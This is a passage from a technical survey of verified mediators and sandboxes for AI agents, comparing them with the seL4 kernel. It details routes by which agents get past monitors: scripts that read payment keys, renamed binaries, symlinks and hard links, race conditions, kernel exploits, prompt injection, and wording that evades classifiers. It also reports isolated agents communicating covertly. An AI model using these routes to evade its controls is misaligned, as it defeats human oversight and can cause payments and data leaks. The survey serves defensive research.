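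FORGE gives an informal argument, not a machine-checked proof, that an action the policy denies never runs if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through injected instructions, adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

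L3M, from researchers at Amazon, is a complete system for running agents, written in Lean. Each agent receives capability tokens for the files, networks and other resources it may use, and every operation on a resource requires the matching token. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main guarantees about the code that runs. One is that a file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders. This addresses the problem of paths such as /work/../home/keys, which PocketFlow's invariant left open. The theorem covers only the text of the path. A symbolic link can make a path that appears to stay inside the agent's folders lead somewhere else, and the code that checks for such links is unproved.

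Other guarantees limit agents that create further agents. When an agent creates another, the new agent's authority cannot exceed its parent's. Eisenach and colleagues show that an agent in the resulting tree can still have more authority than the stored permissions of the agent at the top, because a child also gets access to its parent's own branches in the shared repository, which the parent's stored permissions do not list. Their theorem therefore uses a more complicated limit that includes this access.

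Each of L3M's guarantees covers an individual check. No theorem covers a whole session, and Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the checks work together. For example, their theorem about budgets covers a single batch of loans from a parent to its children. Extending it to an entire run would require another invariant about later loans and repayments, and invariants accounted for most of the work in seL4's first refinement.

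### How the proofs compare with seL4

Tether and L3M run the Lean code that their theorems describe, which avoids much of the problem of showing that the running code matches the verified code. Delays helped rule out running seL4's Haskell prototype as the kernel, but they matter less for a mediator because the tools it controls often take longer to respond. The disadvantage is a larger trusted base, since Lean's compiler and runtime and the operating system beneath them must all work correctly.

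Tether comes closest to combining the three claims for rules that depend on history. It has proofs about the engine, proofs about a realistic policy, and a running engine that uses the same definitions. But its theorems start from a list of abstract actions, while seL4's start from the kernel's actual interface. None of the policy engines has a proof that extends to machine code.

The table gives seL4's size in lines of code. For the other systems, it gives the number of rules, actions or guarantees the proofs cover, or the kind of object the proofs concern.

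| System | What the proofs establish | Lowest layer they reach | Size or extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does only what its specification allows; integrity and confidentiality in suitable configurations | Machine code in some configurations | 8,700 lines of C in 2009 |
| Cedar | Key properties of the language; automatic checks of policies that do not refer to the past | Lean model, with tests linking it to the Rust engine | One language without loops or stored state |
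| Tether | Four properties of the engine; seven invariants of one policy, for runs of any length | Lean code that makes the decisions | 11 kinds of action and 24 rules |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The contract's condition always holds, under four assumptions | Mathematical model of the mediator | One algorithm, plus a proof for each call |
| VeriGuard | A generated policy meets its safety specification | The policy | One policy at a time |
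| FORGE | No machine-checked theorem | None | None |
| L3M | Properties of individual checks | Lean code that performs the checks | Seven main guarantees |

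## Whether every effect passes through the mediator

A policy engine can allow or deny only the requests that reach it. Theorems about a mediator therefore depend on complete mediation, the condition that every effect must pass through the mediator. The mediator must also be able to determine what each request will do, and the layers beneath it must not let the agent tamper with it.

### Complete mediation in kernels and in agents

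In an ordinary operating system, the processor enforces complete mediation. To open a file, a program in user mode executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address the kernel chose at start-up. The program cannot pick a different address, so it cannot skip the kernel's checks. The processor checks memory reads and writes against the kernel's page tables, without entering the kernel each time.

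Many agent frameworks have no such barrier. The framework is often a library in the same process as the tools, and the check is an ordinary line of code that runs the tool if the policy allows the call. Other code in the process can open files or connect to the network without running that line. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, describes current defences as optional hooks that may inspect a tool's parameters but do not control the system calls that follow. A child process started by the tool can still do things the hook would have refused.

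A language model only produces text, so it cannot use these other routes by itself, but it can use them through a tool that runs code it wrote. Suppose the refund agent also has a tool for running Python, and the key to the payment system is stored where that code can read it. The model can then write a script that reads the key and pays out any amount. The theorem about the gateway would still be true, because the refund limit would still hold for every refund that went through the gateway. Tools that run on a model provider's servers also act before the developer's mediator receives anything.

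Removing the agent's other means of acting is more reliable than adding checks to each of them. If only the gateway has the payment key, no script can pay without going through the gateway, wherever the script runs. Engineers can then verify complete mediation by checking who holds the key and where the agent can connect on the network, without reading the agent's code. They do need to check, because METR, an independent evaluator, found that supposedly isolated agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

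*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes enforcing complete mediation in hardware. The model would run on processor cores with no direct connection to storage or network devices. To use a device, it would write a request into shared memory and interrupt a separate core. Software on that core would examine the request and operate the device. This is only a design, and it would need new processors.

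Tools can also affect one another through the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the agents it examined put the results of successive tools into one shared context, with no deliberate isolation between them. A secret in one tool's output can therefore reappear, reworded, in the arguments of the next call. This threatens confidentiality, though not the payment cap. The paper suggests giving each call only the data it needs, with explicit channels in and out.

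### Interface width

The width of an interface is the range of effects that one allowed request can have.

| Request | What the mediator receives | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order | An order number and an amount | One refund |
| Read a file | A path | The model learns the file's contents |
| Run "python report.py" | A line of text | Anything the process has the authority to do |

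For a typed action such as "read this file", the mediator can work out the effect from the arguments, provided it first resolves any links in the path. It can't work out the effect of "python report.py" from the command text alone, because the effect depends on the contents of report.py, which the agent may have written a minute earlier.

A proof about the text of commands can therefore be correct and nearly worthless. Suppose a policy forbids any command containing "curl", a common program for sending web requests, and someone proves that the mediator enforces this rule. The agent can still copy the program under another name or write a few lines of Python that send the same request. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that contains agents' commands through rules the operating system enforces. It uses the command text only as a signal, for example to withdraw network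 access for the rest of the run when a certain program starts.

Developers who want a meaningful proof can either give the agent only narrow actions, or let a command run in isolation and judge it by its effects.

### Exposing only narrow actions

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extreme form of restricting an agent to narrow actions. Before starting, the agent would declare which documents, web domains and tools it needs. It would then receive only the matching operations, such as FetchJSON or SendMessage. Its environment would have no system calls for opening files, starting programs or making network connections, and a separate gateway would hold all passwords and keys. The paper calls this "a conceptual architecture" and reports no prototype.

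The main drawback is that ordinary software cannot run unmodified. Someone also has to write, specify and review each new operation, and an operation may allow more than its name suggests. AgenticOS includes one called RunUnitTest, but a unit test is itself a program, so it can do anything that the confinement around it permits.

Narrow actions can also be harmful in combination. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that fetches data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary to a permitted document and uploads the document. The policy may permit every step even though the sequence leaks the data. They would therefore add information-flow labels and require human approval for risky sequences.

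A programming language can narrow the interface while still letting the agent write code. In *Securing Agents with Tracked Capabilities* (2026), agents write programs in Scala, whose type system tracks which effects each part of a program may have. The type system can, for instance, require code that handles classified data to have no side effects. In the paper's experiments, agents wrote programs that met these rules with no significant loss in task performance. Existing programs in other languages would not get this protection.

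Coding agents are the hardest to limit to narrow actions. *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) observes that they need to run shell commands, read and write files, and use the network, which are the same abilities a program has after an attacker takes it over.

### Running a command before deciding

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built for shell commands, runs each command in a temporary layer before its policy engine decides whether to keep the changes. A tracer follows the command and every process it starts, and works out which files each read and wrote. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request while the engine evaluates everything the command has done so far. The proxy then forwards or drops the request.

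Tether can handle "python report.py" because it doesn't interpret the command's text. But system calls show only that a process read a file, not what it did with the contents. Tether therefore treats every file a process has read as a possible influence on whatever it writes later. Suppose a script reads payroll.csv to count the staff and then writes "finished" to status.txt. Tether gives status.txt the payroll file's label, so the policy may later block a harmless upload.

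Overestimating data flows this way makes Tether less likely to miss a leak but causes false alarms. Sistla and colleagues point out that attacks are rare in practice, so most blocked commands will be harmless. For example, if one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether blocked it along with 4.7% of the harmless runs, as in its tests, about 47 of every 48 blocked runs would be harmless.

The approach also fails if the unproved tracer misses an effect. Sistla and colleagues tested the tracer by generating file operations with known data flows, carrying them out through randomly chosen Linux mechanisms, and checking whether Tether reached the right decision. They also had a language model try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links, which give one file several names.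 Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain.

Some Linux features transfer data without the usual read and write calls, and Tether blocks the ones its developers know about, including shared memory. The prototype can decrypt secure web traffic only to simulated sites. Tracing also slowed the experiments considerably, although faster tracers exist.

Tether also cannot undo network requests. Suppose a script places an order, which the policy allows, records the order in a local file and then tries to change a protected file. Tether refuses the last action and discards all the script's file changes, including the record, but the supplier still has the order. Payments and orders are therefore better handled through narrow actions. An agent that also needs a shell could run its commands under a system like Tether, in an environment without the payment key.

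### The gap between checking and acting

Even when the mediator knows exactly what an action does, the situation can change between the check and the action. The two simultaneous payments of 60 that break the payment mediator's cap of 100 show how this happens:

| Step | Payment A | Payment B | spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0; 60 is within the cap | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads 0; 60 is within the cap | 0 |
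| 3 | Adds 60 and pays | | 60 |
| 4 | | Adds 60 and pays | 120 |

Both checks were correct when the mediator made them, but the basic payment proof covers only one request at a time.

A small difference in the code can hide the error. If the program calculates each new total during the check and stores it later, it stores 60 for both payments. The recorded total is then 60 although 120 has left the account, so the statement "spent never exceeds 100" remains true. The proof therefore also needs the invariant that spent equals the sum of all payments the mediator has allowed.

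An operation is atomic if no other operation can interfere partway through it. For the payment cap, the proof has to establish three things about the code:

- Reading spent, comparing the new total with the cap and storing that total form one atomic operation.
- The payment leaves only after this operation has succeeded.
- The new total is already in storage that survives a crash. Otherwise, a mediator that crashed just after paying could restart with the old total and allow the same amount again.

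The simplest way to achieve atomicity is to handle one request at a time, as the verified versions of seL4 do. A faster method uses a processor instruction that stores the new total only if `spent` still has the value the program read. In the example, payment B's update would fail at step 4 because `spent` has changed from 0 to 60. The mediator would then check again, find that the total would be 120, and refuse the payment. If several copies of the mediator run on different machines, a shared database has to provide the atomic operation, so the database becomes part of the trusted base.

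The request can also change after the check. A Linux program often passes an argument to the kernel by giving the argument's address in memory. Suppose a sandbox reads the destination of a network connection from that address, approves it and lets the original system call continue. The kernel then reads the memory again, and by then another thread may have replaced the destination with an attacker's. Sandlock avoids this by copying the destination once, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. For file paths, it relies on rules inside the kernel, which are not vulnerable to this substitution.

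Trial runs have a similar gap. While a command runs in its temporary layer, another program may change the real files, so applying the command's changes may no longer produce the result the mediator approved. A proof about such a mediator would have to show that nothing else can change the relevant files in the meantime, or that the mediator checks them again before applying the changes.

### The operating system beneath the mediator

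Most mediators and sandboxes for agents run on Linux, which has no correctness proof. Sandlock uses the Linux kernel's Landlock feature to restrict which files and network ports a process can use, and its seccomp feature to filter the process's system calls. Sandlock needs no administrator rights and adds only about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, so it is practical to use for every command an agent runs. Its design assumes that the kernel works, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the attacks it is meant to stop. Sistla and colleagues make the same exclusion for Tether.

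OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, also relies on Landlock and seccomp. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) states that an agent cannot bypass them by escaping its container, which restricts the agent's view of the system. This is plausible if the escape leaves the kernel intact, but both features are part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch them off.

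Moon and Varshney cite the recent example of Copy Fail, a flaw that let attackers gain extra privileges on Linux and had been in the kernel for nearly ten years before its disclosure. If an agent's shell and its mediator shared a kernel with such a flaw, the agent might be able to reset `spent` to zero or steal the payment key. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend combining a verified mediator with a sandbox, which limits the damage from faults below the mediator.

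Giving the agent its own kernel reduces the risk. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, Geiger (2026) recommends running OpenShell inside Red Hat's sandboxed containers, which use virtual machines. The virtual machine confines a kernel exploit, which OpenShell cannot stop. OpenShell is still needed to block data theft because the virtual machine does not filter network traffic.

Operators can go further and put the mediator on a different machine. An agent that takes over its own computer then still lacks the payment key and cannot change the refund limit, unless it also finds a flaw it can reach over the network. For an agent that only uses remote tools, this easy step removes most of the dependence on the agent's kernel. It helps less when the policy covers shell commands and local files, because something on the agent's machine has to observe them.

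### What seL4 would add

The mediator could run as a small program directly on the seL4 kernel, while the agent and its Linux tools ran in a virtual machine. In a configuration with the integrity proof, the mediator would have the same protection as in the earlier refund example. A flaw like Copy Fail would give the agent control of Linux inside its own virtual machine but not of seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, says that virtual machines on seL4 do not share a monitor, so the others remain isolated even if an attacker takes over one monitor.

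A payment mediator would also need a driver for a network card, and seL4's proofs assume that such devices behave properly. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach, makes this assumption safer, but someone has to configure it correctly. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025), a set of slides about building a cloud platform on the kernel, states that seL4 "is not the (only) root of trust". The slides also mention the hardware, firmware and the virtual machine monitor.

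### The kernel–userland gap

seL4's proofs establish what the kernel does each time it runs. The mediator is a user program on seL4, so proving it correct requires a slightly different guarantee about what will be true for the program when a system call returns. Sison calls the difference between these guarantees the kernel–userland gap.

His example is Microkit, a framework for seL4 systems with a fixed layout. Its library contains a loop that waits for a message or signal and then handles it. The reasoning about this loop assumes certain facts about the kernel's "receive" call, and someone still has to derive those facts from the kernel's specification. If something is already waiting, the kernel can return it immediately, and a proof about one run of the kernel may be enough. Otherwise the call unfolds in several stages:

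1. The mediator asks to receive. The kernel marks it as waiting and switches to another program.
2. Other programs run and make any number of system calls, and interrupts arrive.
3. One program sends the signal the mediator is waiting for.
4. The kernel eventually resumes the mediator, and the "receive" call returns.

When the mediator makes a call that blocks on another process, the kernel runs many times before the call returns. The proof has to show that nothing disturbed the mediator while it waited and that the signal arrived correctly. In July 2026, Sison described verifying such calls as "an unsolved problem", as far as his group knew. A mediator spends much of its time waiting for requests, so the problem affects its main loop.

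For each program, the group has defined the part of the kernel's state that matters to that program, including its capabilities, memory and pending signals. In a Microkit system, no other program should have the capabilities to change most of this state. The group has proved that the kernel's "receive" operation leaves most of this state unchanged and returns the expected result when something is already waiting. It was still working on combining such results into a theorem about an entire blocking call.

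The proof would also not cover ordinary software. An agent with a shell needs Linux, and Sison lists the Linux virtual machines in such systems as unverified. seL4 can confine a virtual machine, but it gives the mediator no record of what happens to files inside. A policy that follows labels from file to file, as Tether's does, would need a tracer inside the guest Linux, and an agent that controlled the guest's kernel could falsify the trace. The strongest guarantees would therefore apply to what enters and leaves the virtual machine. An operator could use these guarantees by running each task in its own virtual machine, with only the files that task needs.

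### Whether anyone has built it

No published mediator for AI agents appears to run on seL4. AgenticOS would have a minimal kernel inspired by seL4, but it exists only as a concept. Mickens and colleagues recommend that the software in Guillotine have a formal proof like seL4's, and this too is only a proposal. Cohesix, a research operating system, uses a "formally grounded microkernel" to manage groups of machines with graphics processors, not to check an agent's tool calls.

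Neutrality is building Atoll, a cloud platform on seL4 meant to provide a mathematical proof of isolation between customers' virtual machines. In September 2025, the company planned a working demonstrator by the end of that year and several industrial pilots in 2026. Its slides focus on x86 servers, where seL4's support for virtual machines does not yet have a proof.

Atoll's design also shows how a performance feature could undermine complete mediation. Neutrality plans to use network cards that can appear as several separate devices, so that each component can have its own. Guillotine forbids models from using this feature because its hypervisor, the software that supervises the model, must be able to inspect all traffic. If an operator of a platform like Atoll gave an agent's virtual machine one of these devices, the agent's network traffic could bypass the mediator even if seL4 worked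 correctly.

The closest equivalent already in commercial use is Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, a formally verified component that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS has made it generally available on servers with its Graviton5 processors. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names seL4 as one of the projects that inspired it. A conference abstract by Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), *Nitro Isolation Engine*, mentions covering more functions, including device management and interrupt handling. An operator could run the agent in one of these virtual machines and the mediator in another. The mediator would probably still run on an unverified Linux kernel, but the agent would no longer share that kernel.

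## Whether the proved policy is the one people need

Suppose the programmer of the payment mediator forgot the condition x ≥ 0, and the payment service ignores requests for negative amounts. A model makes three requests, and the mediator allows them all:

| Request | spent afterward | Money that has left the account |
|---|---|---|
| pay(100, Printer) | 100 | 100 |
| pay(−50, Printer) | 50 | 100 |
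| pay(50, Courier) | 100 | 150 |

The proof that `spent` never exceeds 100 still succeeds because it doesn't use the missing condition. The model can repeat the last two requests any number of times, taking another 50 each time. Every payment goes through the mediator and the code meets its specification, but the theorem limits only the value of `spent`. It doesn't limit the money leaving the account, which is what the owner cares about.

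A theorem can be true but be about the wrong quantity. A proof assistant cannot detect this fault, because nothing in the file it checks describes what the owner wanted.

The fault shows up if the specification also tracks paid, the money that has left the account. An allowed request adds x to spent, but adds x to paid only if x is positive. To prove that paid never exceeds 100, the natural invariant to try is paid ≤ spent. It fails at the second request, where paid is 100 and spent is 50, and the failure shows that the condition x ≥ 0 is missing. With that condition restored, the two totals are always equal and the proof succeeds. However, the definition of paid assumes that the payment service moves no money on a negative request. If such a request made Printer return 50, the faulty mediator would have been correct, so someone has to check what the service does.

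Another test is to delete a condition from the policy and see whether the proof fails. Deleting the cap from the correct policy breaks the proof about `spent`, as it should. Deleting `x ≥ 0` does not, so either that condition is unnecessary or the theorem doesn't cover the reason for it. This test takes little work, but it can only flag conditions that someone has already thought of.

### Properties that are true of an empty record

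A proved property can also restrict nothing. For example, "every file in the record of reads is inside the workspace" is vacuously true if the record is always empty.

In Moon and Varshney's study of PocketFlow, an AI pipeline filled in a fixed template of safety properties that had no fields for what the document-retrieving agent did. When the AI that wrote the property had no access to the agent's code, the pipeline used an existing field as a stand-in, and the resulting property was not vacuous. When the AI had access to the code, it identified the mismatch and left the field unwritten. The property about that field was then vacuously true, and Dafny accepted the proof.

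The pipeline had three checks against bad specifications. The specification had to parse, and the proof had to fail both when its main invariant was reduced to almost nothing and when another model planted a plausible error. The vacuous property passed all three because they tested the main invariant, not each safety property separately. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the agent can reach some state in which the field is not empty.

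Impossible assumptions have the same effect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In a mediator's specification, an assumption that no real request satisfies would make any policy look safe. To help prevent this, the specification's author can prove that at least one ordinary request meets all the assumptions.

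### Leaks from permitted steps

Some policies fail even though each of their rules is sensible. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the whole project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an online service. Copying the file is harmless and the user wants to publish the project, but together the two steps make the key public. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, without an attacker.

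They argue that a fixed policy for all tasks can prevent this only with a blanket restriction, such as no network access, which users would soon switch off. That is true of policies that check each call in isolation. Rules that take earlier calls into account do better, and information-flow labels do better still. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether for such cases. The copied configuration file would carry the label of the original, and the policy would block the upload.

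This works only if the original file had the right label. Tether assigns the first labels by matching file names and addresses against patterns that people write, and gives everything else a default label. It would allow the upload of a key stored in settings.json if no pattern matched that name and the default were Public. The theorem that Secret data stay on the local network would still be true, because it covers only data labeled Secret.

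Labels also make it hard to publish a file after removing a secret from it. Suppose the file does have the label Sensitive, and the agent opens it to remove the key. That raises T, the label of everything the agent has read, to Sensitive, and none of Tether's 11 actions lowers it. The policy then blocks the agent from uploading even the cleaned file to an outside website. If the agent had deleted the copy without reading it and written a new file, it could have published the project. A cleaned file can be published only if someone can declare that it no longer contains the secret, and the proof then depends on that judgement.

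### Leaks through refusals

A mediator can also leak information by refusing a request. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an injected instruction that tells an agent to read a protected file. The mediator refuses with the message "permission denied". If a missing file would have produced "file not found", the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to the attacker. Labels do not stop the email, because no data from the file reached the agent. One refusal may reveal little, but an agent that tries hundreds of file names can map what an organisation protects.

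A refusal can reveal only the facts that the decision and its message depend on. If a mediator refuses a request based on the file name, before looking for the file, and always gives the same message, the refusal reveals nothing about whether the file exists. This remedy isn't available when the decision has to depend on something private. Suppose two agents share the payment cap of 100, and the second has spent nothing. If the mediator refuses the second agent's request to pay 30, that agent learns that the first has spent more than 70. Separate caps of 50 would prevent this leak, but then neither agent could make a payment of 60.

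Chinaei's remedy is a monitor that records each refused call as a separate event and links it to the next tool call. A policy can then block an outgoing message that has such a link in its history. The monitor cannot detect whether the refusal influenced the model, so it may block harmless messages that follow one. If only the next call gets a link, an agent might also avoid the link by making an unrelated call first. The monitor blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's test, while a simpler tracker that followed only returned data missed all three. Three attacks demonstrate the idea but are too few to measure how well it works. Chinaei does not claim to prevent every indirect leak.

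### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described an older problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which a deputy, a program with authority of its own, uses that authority for the wrong person. A company's Fortran compiler had permission to write in the system directory where it kept usage statistics and the company kept billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

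Hardy's solution was capabilities. If the user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, the compiler writes with the user's authority. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write to it. seL4 supports this design directly.

Capabilities help much less when the deputy is a language model. A web page gives the model only text, with no capability attached, but that text may lead the model to use a capability it holds for good reasons. Suppose the page contains an instruction to pay Courier 40. If the model follows it, the mediator receives pay(40, Courier), the same request it would receive if the user had wanted the payment. The policy allows the payment, and total spending stays within the limit. The theorem caps the user's loss at 100, but the user may still lose all of that.

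The mediator must track where a request came from to separate the two cases. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that does this with two models and an interpreter. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other extracts values from untrusted text but cannot call tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each call.

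For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read them. But the instruction could still cause Bob's address to be replaced with the attacker's. A policy that documents may go only to people who already have access to them would stop the agent from sending the document to the attacker.

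CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of injected instructions, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. Some of this loss is unavoidable in CaMeL's design, because a request such as "do what the email from my manager asks" requires a plan that depends on text the planning model must not read. The user also has to trust the content of the answers, because an injected sentence can still make a summary false without changing any tool call.

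### Harm in the content of a permitted action

No rule about tools, arguments and history can exclude harms such as a false summary, because an agent can send an honest report or a lie with the same email tool, to the same recipient and at the same length. More than a fifth of the runs in Tether's benchmarks needed a judgement about content.

The usual response is to run a classifier on the content and make the policy depend on its output. Classifiers make mistakes, so the guarantee is at best a limit on how often the policy fails. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) shows how to calculate such a limit over a whole run.

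In one example, an agent wants to send an outside service a request that draws on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a 45% chance that the first contains confidential information and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that flags only messages with a chance above 50% would treat both as safe. But the request violates the policy if either message contains confidential information. If the two are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. A monitor that must keep the risk below 50% therefore has to refuse the request.

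Solko-Breslin and colleagues always use the worst case, because mistakes in one run are often related. The calculation for the exact worst case grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster one that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. If the starting probabilities are right and the estimate is under the limit, the true risk is also under the limit.

Bounds on a tool's failure rate come from trials. Suppose a tool that removes secrets from documents makes no mistakes in 300 tests. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is at most about 1%. If an agent uses it 50 times, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 50%. Long runs therefore need much better tools or much more testing.

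More seriously, the method assumes that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail. An agent that chooses the text can look for wording that the classifier misses, and the classifier's failure rate on that wording may be close to 100%, regardless of the test results. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that the assumption can hold if the classifier receives only trusted input or is robust to such manipulation, but they leave open how to establish this. The proof about payments holds for any model, but once a policy depends on a classifier, the guarantee again depends on how a learned system behaves.

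### Policies that change with the task

seL4's specification describes one interface, which changes slowly and serves every program that runs on the kernel. Everyone who has used the kernel since 2009 has benefited from the work that went into it. (Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 needed "years of expert work on specification", which is fair only if it includes the design of the kernel and the corrections that the proofs led to.)

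A policy engine's specification is equally stable, but the policy it enforces may have to change with the task. Adam and colleagues point out that pushing changes to GitHub is right in one task and wrong in another, depending on what the files contain. The designer of a helicopter's mission computer running seL4 can fix the distribution of capabilities once, but a general assistant may need different permissions every few minutes.

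Nobody appears to have measured how many hours people spend writing such policies, and the available evidence is indirect:

- Adam and colleagues call the manual specifications that some defences need for outside tools laborious to create and hard to keep up to date. Their own system takes the policy as given.
- CaMeL's developers list the need for users to write and maintain policies as one of its main limitations.
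- Sistla and colleagues used one policy of 24 rules for all their tasks and changed only the starting labels. This is the most encouraging result, but all the tasks were software and system administration.

AI can write the policies too, and some systems already generate one from each user's request. The danger is that nobody checks whether the policy matches what the user meant. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A policy is harder to check than a mathematical translation because a request such as "tidy up my accounts" is less precise than a mathematical statement.

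A policy prover reduces how much people have to check by comparing two policies, as Cedar's analysis tool does with an old policy and a new one. An operator writes a boundary that no task may exceed, and an agent or another program proposes a policy for each task. The prover either shows that the policy stays within the boundary or returns an action that the policy allows but the boundary forbids. For instance, if the boundary lets agents only read from a company's code store and the policy also lets them write, the prover might return a request to overwrite a particular file, which reviewers can judge much more easily than a page of rules.

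*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) explains how NVIDIA checks permission changes in its OpenShell sandbox by translating policies into formulas for the solver Z3. The checks are meant for long runs, when an agent may need new access many times. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, they include access that comes from connected services, and the results can go to human or AI reviewers. The boundary can stay the same for months, which restores some of the stability of seL4's interface.

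The prover compares two written policies, so it can't detect a mistake in the boundary itself. Checking policies one at a time also doesn't show that they are safe together. If the boundary is a total of 100 and two agents each get a policy with a cap of 60, each policy is within the boundary, but together the agents can spend 120. Rules about earlier actions are another difficulty. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives two reasons for NVIDIA's move to Cedar: a solver can always settle whether one Cedar policy allows more than another, and Cedar offers a path to rules about earlier actions. These reasons are in tension, since Dogwood gained such rules but lost the automatic analysis of whole policies.

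### The dispute over proof-based AI safety

A wider argument about proofs and AI also centres on whether people can write down what they need. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only sure way to control very capable AI is to build systems that provably meet human requirements, because no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They expect AI to do most of the proving, and the recent proofs of whole programs support that expectation.

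*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

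Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. To prove that an AI system will not cause a pandemic, someone would need an accurate model of biology and human behaviour, and detailed measurements of the present state of both. Neither exists, and Dickson doubts that better AI will soon supply them. He adds that a proof about a design does not show that a particular machine matches it, so people still have to inspect the machine.

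Verification practitioners raise other doubts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, stress that a proof about a model of a program may not apply to the program. In the abstract for a keynote at the 2026 seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability", since every component can behave as proven while the whole remains unpredictable, as the two agents with caps of 60 show on a small scale.

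Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a mediator, because a mediator doesn't need to predict the world. To make it enforce a limit on payments, its designers need to know what the payment service does with a request, but not what the supplier does with the money. The harm is the payment itself, which is an event in a computer system that people designed. The same is true of deleting files or sending a labelled document to an outside address.

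Even in this narrow setting, an accurate model takes work. Device drivers are a good test, because a network card is about as simple and as digital as any part of the outside world. Liam Murphy writes in his abstract for the same summit that the datasheets normally used to model a device are often wrong or incomplete. His group at UNSW Sydney instead derives the model from the source code of the hardware design. This is possible because the device was engineered, whereas biology has no such source code. The example therefore supports both Dickson's point that modelling is hard and the mediator defenders' point that digital systems are a much easier case.

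Dickson's point about inspection applies fully to a mediator. Someone has to confirm that the payment key is only where the design puts it, and that the operator is running the configuration the proof covers. For one gateway this is a routine audit, but it has to be repeated whenever the system changes.

The escape fails when a digital action matters because of its later consequences. An agent that orders custom DNA sends a supplier a string of letters and a payment. The mediator can limit the price, the supplier and the number of orders, but judging whether the sequence is dangerous requires knowledge of biology. Its policy could require a screening service to approve every order, and a proof could establish that no order goes out without that approval, but the proof would not make the service better at recognising dangerous sequences.
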